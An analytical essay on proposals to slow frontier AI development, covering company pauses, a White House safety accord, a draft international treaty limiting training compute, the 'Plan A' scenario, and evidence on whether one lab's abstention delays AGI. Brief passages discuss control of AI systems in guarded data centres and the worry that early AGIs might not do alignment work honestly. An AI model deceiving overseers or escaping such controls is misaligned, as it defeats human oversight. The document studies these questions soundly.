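These steps are small compared with what Amodei wants the law to require. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest legal wait he proposes, and he calls the measures experiments, not permanent commitments. The difference is reasonable, because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, while a legal wait binds them too. A delay to pretraining also leaves a company free to improve its existing models in other ways. Still, a six-week delay matters when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

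### The White House Accord

The nearest thing to a joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
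- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or requires it to wait. The outside auditor can report a problem. By the test Rosenbacke and colleagues offer, the accord could improve detection and perhaps help people challenge a decision, but only the company can stop the work, including a training run. The accord's modest demands may explain why Huang could sign it after dissenting from Amodei's essay.

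The signatories left room for later laws but didn't promise any. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

### Self-interest, or too little?

Sacks had been less generous two weeks earlier, on the night of the September endorsements, when he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies, or an "election-season psyop". Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress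 to Regulate AI* that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

Both companies have since partly met Sacks's challenge by delaying work, and Anthropic did so without a scandal forcing it to. Its sacrifice may be smaller than it looks, because its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. That is only one day's trading, but it suggests investors didn't see caution as a disaster for the business. The draft law is better evidence of sincerity, because a company seeking friendly rules would be unlikely to ask for an agency that could block its own training runs, or for states to remain free to regulate it more strictly. Rules for frontier AI could still protect established companies, but they would weigh most heavily on Anthropic and its closest rivals.

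The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei from the other direction. He objects to the "race to the top", Amodei's long-standing theory of how a careful company improves its competitors. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. Amodei concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and drawing others into both races. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because the "top" itself is "woefully inadequate", especially since Amodei admits that a company can have some of the same influence from second place.

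Mowshowitz also objects to the plan's assumption that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risk very small. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says Amodei asserts the larger claim without really arguing for it. If that claim is wrong, a slower pace only postpones the disaster unless someone is prepared to stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it lost confidence, but for now Anthropic itself would decide when that had happened.

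Mowshowitz agrees with much of the proposed law. He too wants states to remain free to regulate frontier AI, and he wants regulation in addition to legal liability, whereas Sacks would rely on liability instead of an approval process. So the criticism that pacing leaves the decision to the companies applies mainly to what they have done so far. OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume training, and Anthropic will do the same in January. Amodei's draft law would let an agency overrule both companies, but Congress hasn't passed it.

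## The case for a moratorium by treaty

Under pacing, companies keep building more capable AI while safety researchers try to keep up. Supporters of a moratorium doubt that this gives researchers enough time. They think nobody should build superintelligence until scientists can show that it is safe and the public agrees to it. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, models the effects of Amodei's measures. He estimates that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would put off the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, or slightly more.

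These estimates are very uncertain, but even delays several times longer would fall well short of the many years Lifland thinks people need to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories included Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook. The Decoder reported that they asked all laboratories to stop developing anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted laboratories to spend the time agreeing on safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused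 to pause. They argued that people could meanwhile enjoy a long "AI summer" with existing systems.

No major AI company paused development, and no government required one to. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it contained no call to stop development.

The 2023 letter lacked any enforcement, and its six-month pause would have ended whether or not anyone had made AI safer. In October 2025 the institute launched a Statement on Superintelligence that replaced the fixed period with conditions. Its signatories want a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the plan has "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*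 (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

The signatories don't all describe what they signed the same way. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Which description fits better probably depends on whether anyone can meet the conditions.

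The Future of Life Institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides that figure into 34% for "until" and 30% for "never". Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because about 31% chose neither a halt nor the fastest possible development.

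### A draft treaty

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a possible treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries stopped. They therefore want a halt that covers every country.

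The United States and China would found the agreement and form its executive council, which would act only when both agreed. A technical body would run the inspections. Other states would have a strong reason to join, because only members could own large clusters of AI chips or the factories that make them. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

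The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so its rules limit the compute used in training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| A new model, above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
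| A new model, from 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed techniques |
| A new model, below 10²² | No approval needed |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the European threshold. It would rule out training another DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training would produce something dangerous. The treaty is also meant to stop development before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, so in practice it would halt the pursuit of AGI too.

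Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them, while inspectors checked, with the help of cameras and power meters, that nobody was training a forbidden model. If inspectors couldn't tell whether someone was, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

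To catch secret projects, the draft relies on national intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers, and asylum for whistleblowers. A member could also request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site within 24 hours. But the council has to approve each one by consensus, so it seems the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself.

Members would first enforce the treaty through diplomacy, trade restrictions and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project by hacking it, seize its chips, or destroy them in a military strike. Other members would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. A state could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment first, and the others could still act against it.

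The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods work, strong controls on misuse exist, and a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to take over development. They think this could take decades. They don't expect governments to accept the whole package now, so they also describe a gradual route that starts with hotlines and shared information about data centres.

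Part of the draft is already out of date. It lets people keep running existing models because those of August 2025 didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. Companies now use AI heavily for that purpose, and a government that adopted the draft unchanged today would let them keep running automated researchers. The draft came with a warning that this could happen, and that a later treaty would then also have to control how people use models, which is harder to check and more intrusive.

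### Why the treaty would restrict ideas as well as chips

The draft would also ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues say they aren't excited about this, but think limits on compute would fail without it.

They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Inspectors could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which the authors consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

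Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold, a gain equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes a different treaty. It describes Plan A, a year-by-year scenario meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States makes wise choices and other countries behave as they plausibly would. Without a deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause new training runs while they negotiate the details, and then resume under a ceiling on capabilities that they raise together. In 2035 they pause again, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. They restart in 2040,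 once confident that more capable AI will be safe.

During the pause, the two countries would put enormous numbers of these expert-level AIs to work on alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the plan's safety depends mainly on control, which means keeping the AIs in guarded data centres they can't escape from while other AIs and people monitor them. These measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so development would stop before that point.

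Plan A would make research public, whereas the treaty draft would suppress it. Companies would publish their algorithms, so every country could see a dangerous idea and agree to ban it, though the models' weights would stay secret. *A short summary of AI 2040* also describes a scheme called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its chips before its rival could seize them.

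Plan A would not feel like a pause to most people. "We're not exactly de-growthers," the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

The project considered a complete halt, which it calls Plan S, and thinks even a well-run one could plausibly collapse within about a decade. Astral Codex Ten points out that the main US–Russian treaties on nuclear arsenals lasted about three decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Cheats could also use hidden chips. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret effort using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. On this view, a long halt gives cheats time to win, so the world should use the agreement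 before it fails.

Scher and colleagues would reply that Plan A depends on the AIs it is meant to make safe. They call relying on early AGIs "an irresponsible gamble", because these systems may not be able to solve alignment or may not do the work honestly. The choice between the plans depends on how long an agreement would last, and whether working with more capable AI would reduce the danger faster than it added to it. Nobody has good evidence on either question yet. In the meantime, Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating either plan with China.

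### The burden on free inquiry

Under the draft treaty, nobody in a member state could fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They would still allow work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. They also note that since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. But courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional.

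A method that trains one kind of AI often works for others, whereas information about bomb design has few other uses. Google researchers presented the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, so an official applying the draft's exemption for specific applications might well have allowed it.

The draft has a second safeguard. Even if a new technique slipped past the research ban, nobody could use it in a medium-sized training run until the technical body approved it. Even an imperfect ban could slow progress a great deal, because most researchers want to keep their jobs and stay within the law. It would directly affect a fairly small group, since the authors estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. The sacrifice is still large, and someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could reasonably refuse to make it.

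### Surveillance and force

Most people would notice little monitoring, since few hobbyists own half a million dollars' worth of chips, but AI researchers would notice much more. American and Chinese officials could interview them, governments could track where they work, and auditors could sit inside organizations that used to do AI research. A government could easily use these powers against dissidents.

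Scher and colleagues answer that continuing as now is a greater threat to freedom, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They would limit the new powers by defining them narrowly, making them transparent and sharing control among states. This is a good answer to someone who wants to race, but a weaker one to someone who wants a national licensing system, which could hold back the same few companies without asking foreign officials to question scientists. Surveillance could also grow over time, since Scher and colleagues already suggest that the limit might have to fall from 16 chips to 8.

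Military force is harder to defend. A member with "credible evidence" could strike first and face the council's review afterwards. Since the council needs consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The paper argues that states already use force this way, as Israel and the United States did against Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and that written rules could prevent some abuse. Its draft treaty forbids annexation and regime change, and requires an attacker to state publicly what would end the operation. These rules might restrain strikes on small countries, but nobody could safely bomb data centres in China or the United States, so those two countries' compliance would depend mostly on each wanting the other to comply.

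### Could a temporary halt become permanent?

Bostrom's warning that a moratorium might never end applies to this draft treaty. Both founding powers would have to agree to lift the halt, so one that was behind, or that had come to prefer a world without AGI, could prolong it. At the current death rate, some 1.1 billion people would die during a twenty-year halt. AGI might save many of them, though not all.

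The draft would preserve some of AI's benefits by leaving existing models and specialized medical AI in use, and members would review the agreement every three years. The draft also argues that leaders can shorten a halt that proves longer than necessary, but nobody could undo an extinction. This is right about the stakes but a bit too optimistic about the politics, since agencies and voters get used to a ban, and each new government would have to take responsibility for ending it.

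Members could instead agree that the halt lapses unless both powers renew it, but then either power could restart the race by refusing to renew. The AI Futures Project's planned restart also avoids an endless halt, though it risks putting pressure on officials to declare AI safe on schedule. Early collapse seems likelier than a permanent halt, because the halt lasts only as long as both powers cooperate.

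### No agreed test for "safe"

The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't define "broad scientific consensus", and experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. A strict definition would let a small minority block development forever, while a loose one might let companies proceed over serious objections. Also, if Amodei is right that only capable models show how training goes wrong, researchers under a halt could keep studying today's systems but would learn little about the next ones.

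Supporters can fairly answer that if nobody knows how to show that superintelligence is safe, that is a reason not to build it. Amodei's plan also requires evidence of safety before models cross each threshold, so the same objection applies to it. The main difference is that a moratorium stops development until experts agree, while Amodei's plan lets companies keep improving their models up to the next threshold. An agency then has to judge evidence that experts still dispute.

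The draft treaty's demand for years of success in alignment research is more concrete than the Statement, but it doesn't specify which successes would count. Methods that work on weaker systems might not work on a superintelligence. Plan A would let researchers test their methods on AI at the level of top human experts. Those tests should be more informative, but researchers would have to build that AI before knowing whether it was safe.

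### Who speaks for the public?

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

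Support for a complete halt is less clear. In September, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. People may answer differently when a question mentions superintelligence, or they may not have firm views yet. Many also seem resigned, since a majority in the Future of Life Institute's survey (2025) expected someone to build superhuman AI anyway.

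A poll isn't consent, either. All these surveys covered only Americans, who make up about 4% of the people at risk. Their elected government has rejected a slowdown, and President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's citizens can't vote their leaders out. When the institute asked who should decide the course of advanced AI, respondents put international scientific organizations first and national government agencies close behind, but no scientific body has the authority to forbid AGI research.

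Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, replies that no AI company has asked humanity's permission. A halt at least lets people make the choice later. That supports a temporary halt, but it doesn't show who could legitimately end one. The draft treaty gives that power to the American and Chinese governments, and its authors don't include public consent, the Statement's second condition, among their suggested conditions for lifting the halt.

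## Does one person's or one company's abstention change the date?

Most of the arguments so far depend on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person or group did not. Williams's chemist can't slow weapons research by refusing the job if a keener rival immediately takes it. A company that stops alone delays AGI only if its rivals would have taken longer to build it. There is some evidence on how much longer rivals take, but little of it comes from AI.

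### How often do people make the same discovery?

The usual evidence is a list of discoveries that two or more people made independently. Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 cases in 1922, and Merton and the sociologist Elinor Barber examined 264 in 1961. (Roughly) Daily (2025), which puts Merton's total at 261, adds newer cases such as the jet engine and the integrated circuit.

The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that such lists show only that multiple discovery is possible. Their compilers didn't count the discoveries that one person made alone, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Clancy looked for studies that allow one:

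- In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 scientists, and 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance over a whole project was about 2.5%.
- Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, usually deposit each finished structure in a confidential database before publishing. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could therefore see the losers of a race as well as the winners. They found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.
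- The American patent office ruled on 1,329 disputes between rival inventors from 1998 to 2014. Even if all of them were real multiples, that is about 0.02% of the patents granted on applications from roughly the same period.

Suppose a scientist drops an idea, and the chance that someone else publishes it is 2–3% a year. Clancy calculates that the idea is more likely than not to remain unpublished twenty years later. At 2.5% a year, the average wait for someone else to publish it would be forty years.

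Figures like these may leave out the duplicates that, as Kelly noted, scientists abandon when someone else publishes first. The historian John Hedley Brooke recounts that Merton took scientists' anxiety about being first as evidence that most single discoveries were multiples forestalled in this way. That anxiety shows that scientists expect rivals, but they may not have them. Merton's point does apply to the protein figures, though, because the database contains only finished structures and would not include a team that gave up halfway when a competitor published.

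The averages also include many papers that hardly anyone wanted to write, whereas important problems attract more people. In the main protein data, the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy suggests that if an important idea had a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, it would have only a 12% chance of staying undiscovered for twenty years. He concludes that when people can see an idea will matter, others are likely to find it if its discoverer doesn't, but that this is much less likely for ideas that turn out to matter only later.

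People can easily see that AGI will matter, but they may not recognize the importance of a method that makes it easier to build. Few people in 2017 could have known what the transformer would lead to. So a researcher who declines to publish an odd idea that nobody else is pursuing might delay AGI more than a team that declines to train the next, slightly larger model. But the researcher probably couldn't tell in advance which odd idea would have this effect.

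Clancy also describes what happened when politics separated scientists. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and citations to the other side's work fell by 85%. Judging by their titles, the two sides' papers grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years before learning that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Evidently, scientists who start with the same knowledge don't always make the same discoveries on the same schedule. AI companies are much less isolated, so their research will probably diverge less.

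### What counts as the same discovery?

Any count of discoveries made more than once depends on how similar two discoveries must be to count as the same. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2017) gives a very clear example. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence useful for adding up powers, were published posthumously in a Japanese book by Takakazu Seki in 1712 and a Swiss one by Jacob Bernoulli in 1713. Historians think the two men worked independently.

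Other apparent cases of simultaneous discovery were really different discoveries. Several people are credited with discovering in the nineteenth century that energy is conserved. The historian Thomas Kuhn, quoted by Whitty, thought this was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation", because they had found different pieces of the theory, which others soon put together. Even when two people have the same idea, they may have reached it differently and described it in different words. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that social scientists have argued for decades about how similar two discoveries must be to count as the same.

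Multiples (independent discoveries of the same thing) are common only if "the same thing" is defined broadly. A broad definition seems right for the timing of AGI, because people who fear a capability will fear it whichever method produced it. This makes AI companies more replaceable than the figures for scientific papers suggest, since two companies can build equally dangerous models with different code.

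### A thousand apples

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that luck could produce most multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. In his example, a thousand blindfolded people each reach at random for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Each person has a 999/1000 chance of missing a particular apple, so the chance that everyone misses it is (999/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Another 37% of apples have exactly one hand on them, and the remaining 26% have two or more.

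The table compares the apples with Merton and Barber's list.

| People who made the discovery | Apples, out of 1,000 | Merton and Barber's cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 264 | 264 |

The match is very close, yet no apple was certain to be picked, since each had a 37% chance of staying on the tree. Someone who looked only at the picked apples would find that more than one person had reached for 42% of them, and might easily conclude that people were bound to find every apple.

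If one person stays at home, the expected number of apples picked falls by about a third of an apple, from 632. If half the people stay at home, the share picked falls from 63% to 39%. One abstention therefore makes almost no difference, though many together make a large one. Merton gave a similar warning about research funding. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many searchers it takes to make a solution likely. If funders kept reducing the number of searchers, he wrote, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

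In *Select Publication Abstracts*, the psychologist Dean Simonton summarizes his tests of Price's idea. The Poisson distribution, the mathematics behind the apples, accounts for almost all the variation in both famous lists. In a study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he found the most support for chance, followed by the theory that discoveries come when the time is ripe. He also estimated that people miss more than a third of possible discoveries.

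That last number should be treated with caution, because nobody can count missed discoveries. Simonton simulated several versions of the chance model, and they gave similar figures for how often two, three or four people would make the same discovery but different figures for how many discoveries everyone would miss. So Price and Simonton have a good argument against inferring inevitability from a list of multiples, but no reliable estimate of how much science goes undiscovered.

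Scientists also don't choose problems at random, as the chance model assumes. The model predicts about one discovery with six or more discoverers, but there were eleven, which suggests that some discoveries are much easier to see than others. If a discovery has an average of five discoverers, the chance that nobody makes it is below 1%. With an average of four, it is still below 2%. AGI must be among the most visible research goals ever, so the model gives little reason to think that people will overlook it. The model can't predict when someone will achieve it, because each researcher in the model makes only one attempt.

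### From apples to dates

Suppose that *n* equally capable groups search independently for AGI, and that each has the same small chance of success every month, however long it has already searched. The average wait for the first success is then proportional to 1/*n*, so if one group leaves, the wait is multiplied by *n*/(*n* − 1). With five groups, an average wait of four years would become five years.

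| Equal searchers at the start | Delay to a four-year wait if one leaves |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 years |
| 5 | 1 year |
| 20 | 2.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1.5 days |
| 5,000 | 7 hours |

The last row roughly matches Scher and colleagues' count of researchers at the top AI companies. On these assumptions, an ordinary researcher's resignation delays AGI by less than a working day, while the abstention of one of five leading companies delays it by a year.

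Searchers are rarely equal, but the calculation can easily account for that. If a company that accounts for 40% of the total chance of success leaves, a four-year wait becomes six years and eight months. If a researcher who accounts for 1% leaves, the wait grows by about two weeks.

The assumption of a constant monthly chance is harder to defend. It implies that a company that has worked on AGI for three years is no closer to it than when it started. But companies build on their earlier models, so progress looks more like a race. If every company moves at a steady pace and the leader stops, AGI is delayed by the time the runner-up needs to close the gap between them, no matter how many other companies are competing. A company behind the runner-up can drop out without changing the date.

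It is also doubtful that the companies progress independently. If they are all waiting for the same new generation of chips, they will be ready at about the same time, and losing one will hardly change the date. The calculation also assumes that the departing group's staff, chips and customers disappear with it. If its rivals take them over, the rivals will search faster.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

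Economists have used the unexpected deaths of prominent scientists in mid-career as natural experiments to study how a field develops without one of its leading researchers.

In "Superstar Extinction" (2010), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared the scientists' coauthors with similar researchers whose eminent coauthors had lived. After the deaths, the coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and did not recover. So other people did not fully replace what the eminent scientists had contributed to their coauthors' work.

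"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019), by Azoulay and two coauthors, compared the fields of 452 star scientists who had died early with similar fields whose stars were still alive. Each field was a narrow cluster of closely related papers. After a death, the star's collaborators published about a fifth fewer papers in the field, but outsiders, who had never worked with the star, published about 8% more. Outsiders far outnumber collaborators, and the field's total output did not detectably fall. The outsiders also drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

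This is good evidence that a field can lose even its most prominent member without slowing down. Newcomers may even have found it easier to enter once the star was gone. It is weaker evidence about any particular discovery, because the outsiders did other work that turned out to be valuable instead of finishing the dead scientist's experiments. The economists also counted papers and citations, which can't show whether a specific result arrived a year late.

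Industrial inventors also seem hard for their teammates to replace. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell (2018) used American tax and patent records to study inventors who died young. Eight years after the death, their former co-inventors had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, than comparable inventors. A frontier company that lost an important researcher might suffer similarly, even if it filled the vacancy within weeks.

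A resignation also differs from a death. Someone who leaves for a rival takes their knowledge there, which could leave the date unchanged or bring it forward. Someone who leaves to warn the public, as Coxon did, may change the date by influencing what governments do, which none of these studies measures. When a researcher has no unusual idea and no public voice, leaving probably has very little effect.

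### How quickly AI companies catch up

For companies, the evidence is how quickly one matches another. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI said the model performed better with more reinforcement learning and more time to reason, but kept the details secret and hid most of the reasoning from users.

Google released an experimental model of the same kind as OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, about four months after the o1 preview and six weeks after the full version. On the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 79.2%. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced a comparable model on the same day as DeepSeek. Rivals had taken longer to catch up with GPT-4, which OpenAI released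 in March 2023. They needed most of a year to match it clearly.

DeepSeek's R1 followed o1 by only four months, but it might have taken longer without OpenAI's work. DeepSeek's researchers knew that o1's approach worked and roughly what it involved. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs. DeepSeek denied copying o1's reasoning, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model included text written by OpenAI's models. However, several laboratories were already working on reasoning, and the similar models that arrived within months of each other can't all have been started from nothing in September.

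More systematic measures also give gaps of months. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Amodei put the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months, but the leading American companies are closer together than that.

These figures may differ partly because they measure different things. Benchmarks can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is, because it can prepare its model for well-known tests without matching the leader at everyday work. Release dates can also be misleading, because companies use their strongest models internally before they sell them, if they sell them at all. A rival that matches the leader's product in three months may be more than three months behind the leader's best unreleased model.

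Still, the short gaps limit what one company can achieve alone. Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's delay to pretraining works out to roughly one day gained for every two or three weeks of delay. That is a forecaster's judgement about one partial pause, and a leading company that gave up frontier development entirely would presumably gain the world more time.

### Does the leader speed up its rivals?

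If the leading company abstained, the company behind it might slow down without a leader to follow. The delay could therefore be longer than the current gap between them.

A leader helps its rivals by showing them that something is possible, which saves them from exploring approaches that fail. It also trains engineers they later hire and frightens them into spending more. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management reportedly declared a "code red", and the company announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February. Google had built similar systems earlier but had been slow to release them. Amodei concedes this drawback when he defends the "race to the top".

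Leaders can also hold rivals back. When one approach is clearly winning, investors and researchers have less reason to try another, much as outsiders seem to have avoided fields that a star scientist dominated. If a company stops, its resources may still go towards building AGI elsewhere. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. The board reversed its decision within days. If it hadn't, much of OpenAI's work might have continued at Microsoft.

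The following made-up examples show how much the date depends on these effects. In each, the leading company would have built AGI in four years but stops today.

| What happens to the others | Delay |
|---|---|
| Four equal rivals keep searching, each with a constant chance of success | 1 year |
| The runner-up is four months behind and doesn't need the leader's help | 4 months |
| The runner-up is four months behind with the leader's help, and would be ten months behind without it | 10 months |
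| The runner-up hires the leader's staff, takes over its chips and makes up the four months | None |

AI seems to have developed more like the steady race than the lottery, so if a leading company stopped in late 2026, a delay of some months looks more likely than one of years. If a company in fourth or fifth place stopped, the direct effect would probably be close to zero, unless the leaders were racing partly because of that company. These are guesses about one company stopping alone. If three of the five companies in the lottery model stopped, the four-year wait would grow to ten years.

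### What would settle the question

Better records would help most, if they showed when each company first reached a given capability internally, not just when it released a product, and what it had learned from its rivals by then. Companies could deposit dated, sealed descriptions of their methods with an outside body, as structural biologists do with protein structures. If two companies had independently recorded the same method before either announced it, that would be strong evidence that neither was essential. If followers nearly always started work after an announcement, the leader probably mattered much more than the gap suggests.

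The recent pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic are also natural experiments of a sort. Evaluators inside rival companies could check whether those companies kept to their training schedules, sped up to take the lead, or slowed down because they felt less competitive pressure. Two short pauses wouldn't prove much, particularly when the companies were responding to the same incidents and political pressure. A longer pause would be more informative, but a company that believes it is replaceable has little reason to volunteer for one.

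## Has research been held back on purpose before?

If one company stopped alone, it would probably delay AGI by only months. A whole field, or the government that pays for most of its research, might delay it longer. Scientists and governments have tried to hold back research several times since 1939, first in physics and then mostly in biology. They have held back things as different as a single number and a pregnancy, and the results have varied widely.

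### Fission, 1939 to 1940

Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before the discovery that uranium could split. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. The leading British physicists disliked the idea of secret science and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of his early versions. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, uses letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

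News of fission reached New York in January 1939. If each splitting nucleus released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and a bomb might be possible. On 2 February Szilard wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. In his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled proposing that physicists publish nothing if a chain reaction proved possible. According to Weart, the letter was more tentative and mainly told Joliot-Curie that a cable might follow. No cable came for weeks, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

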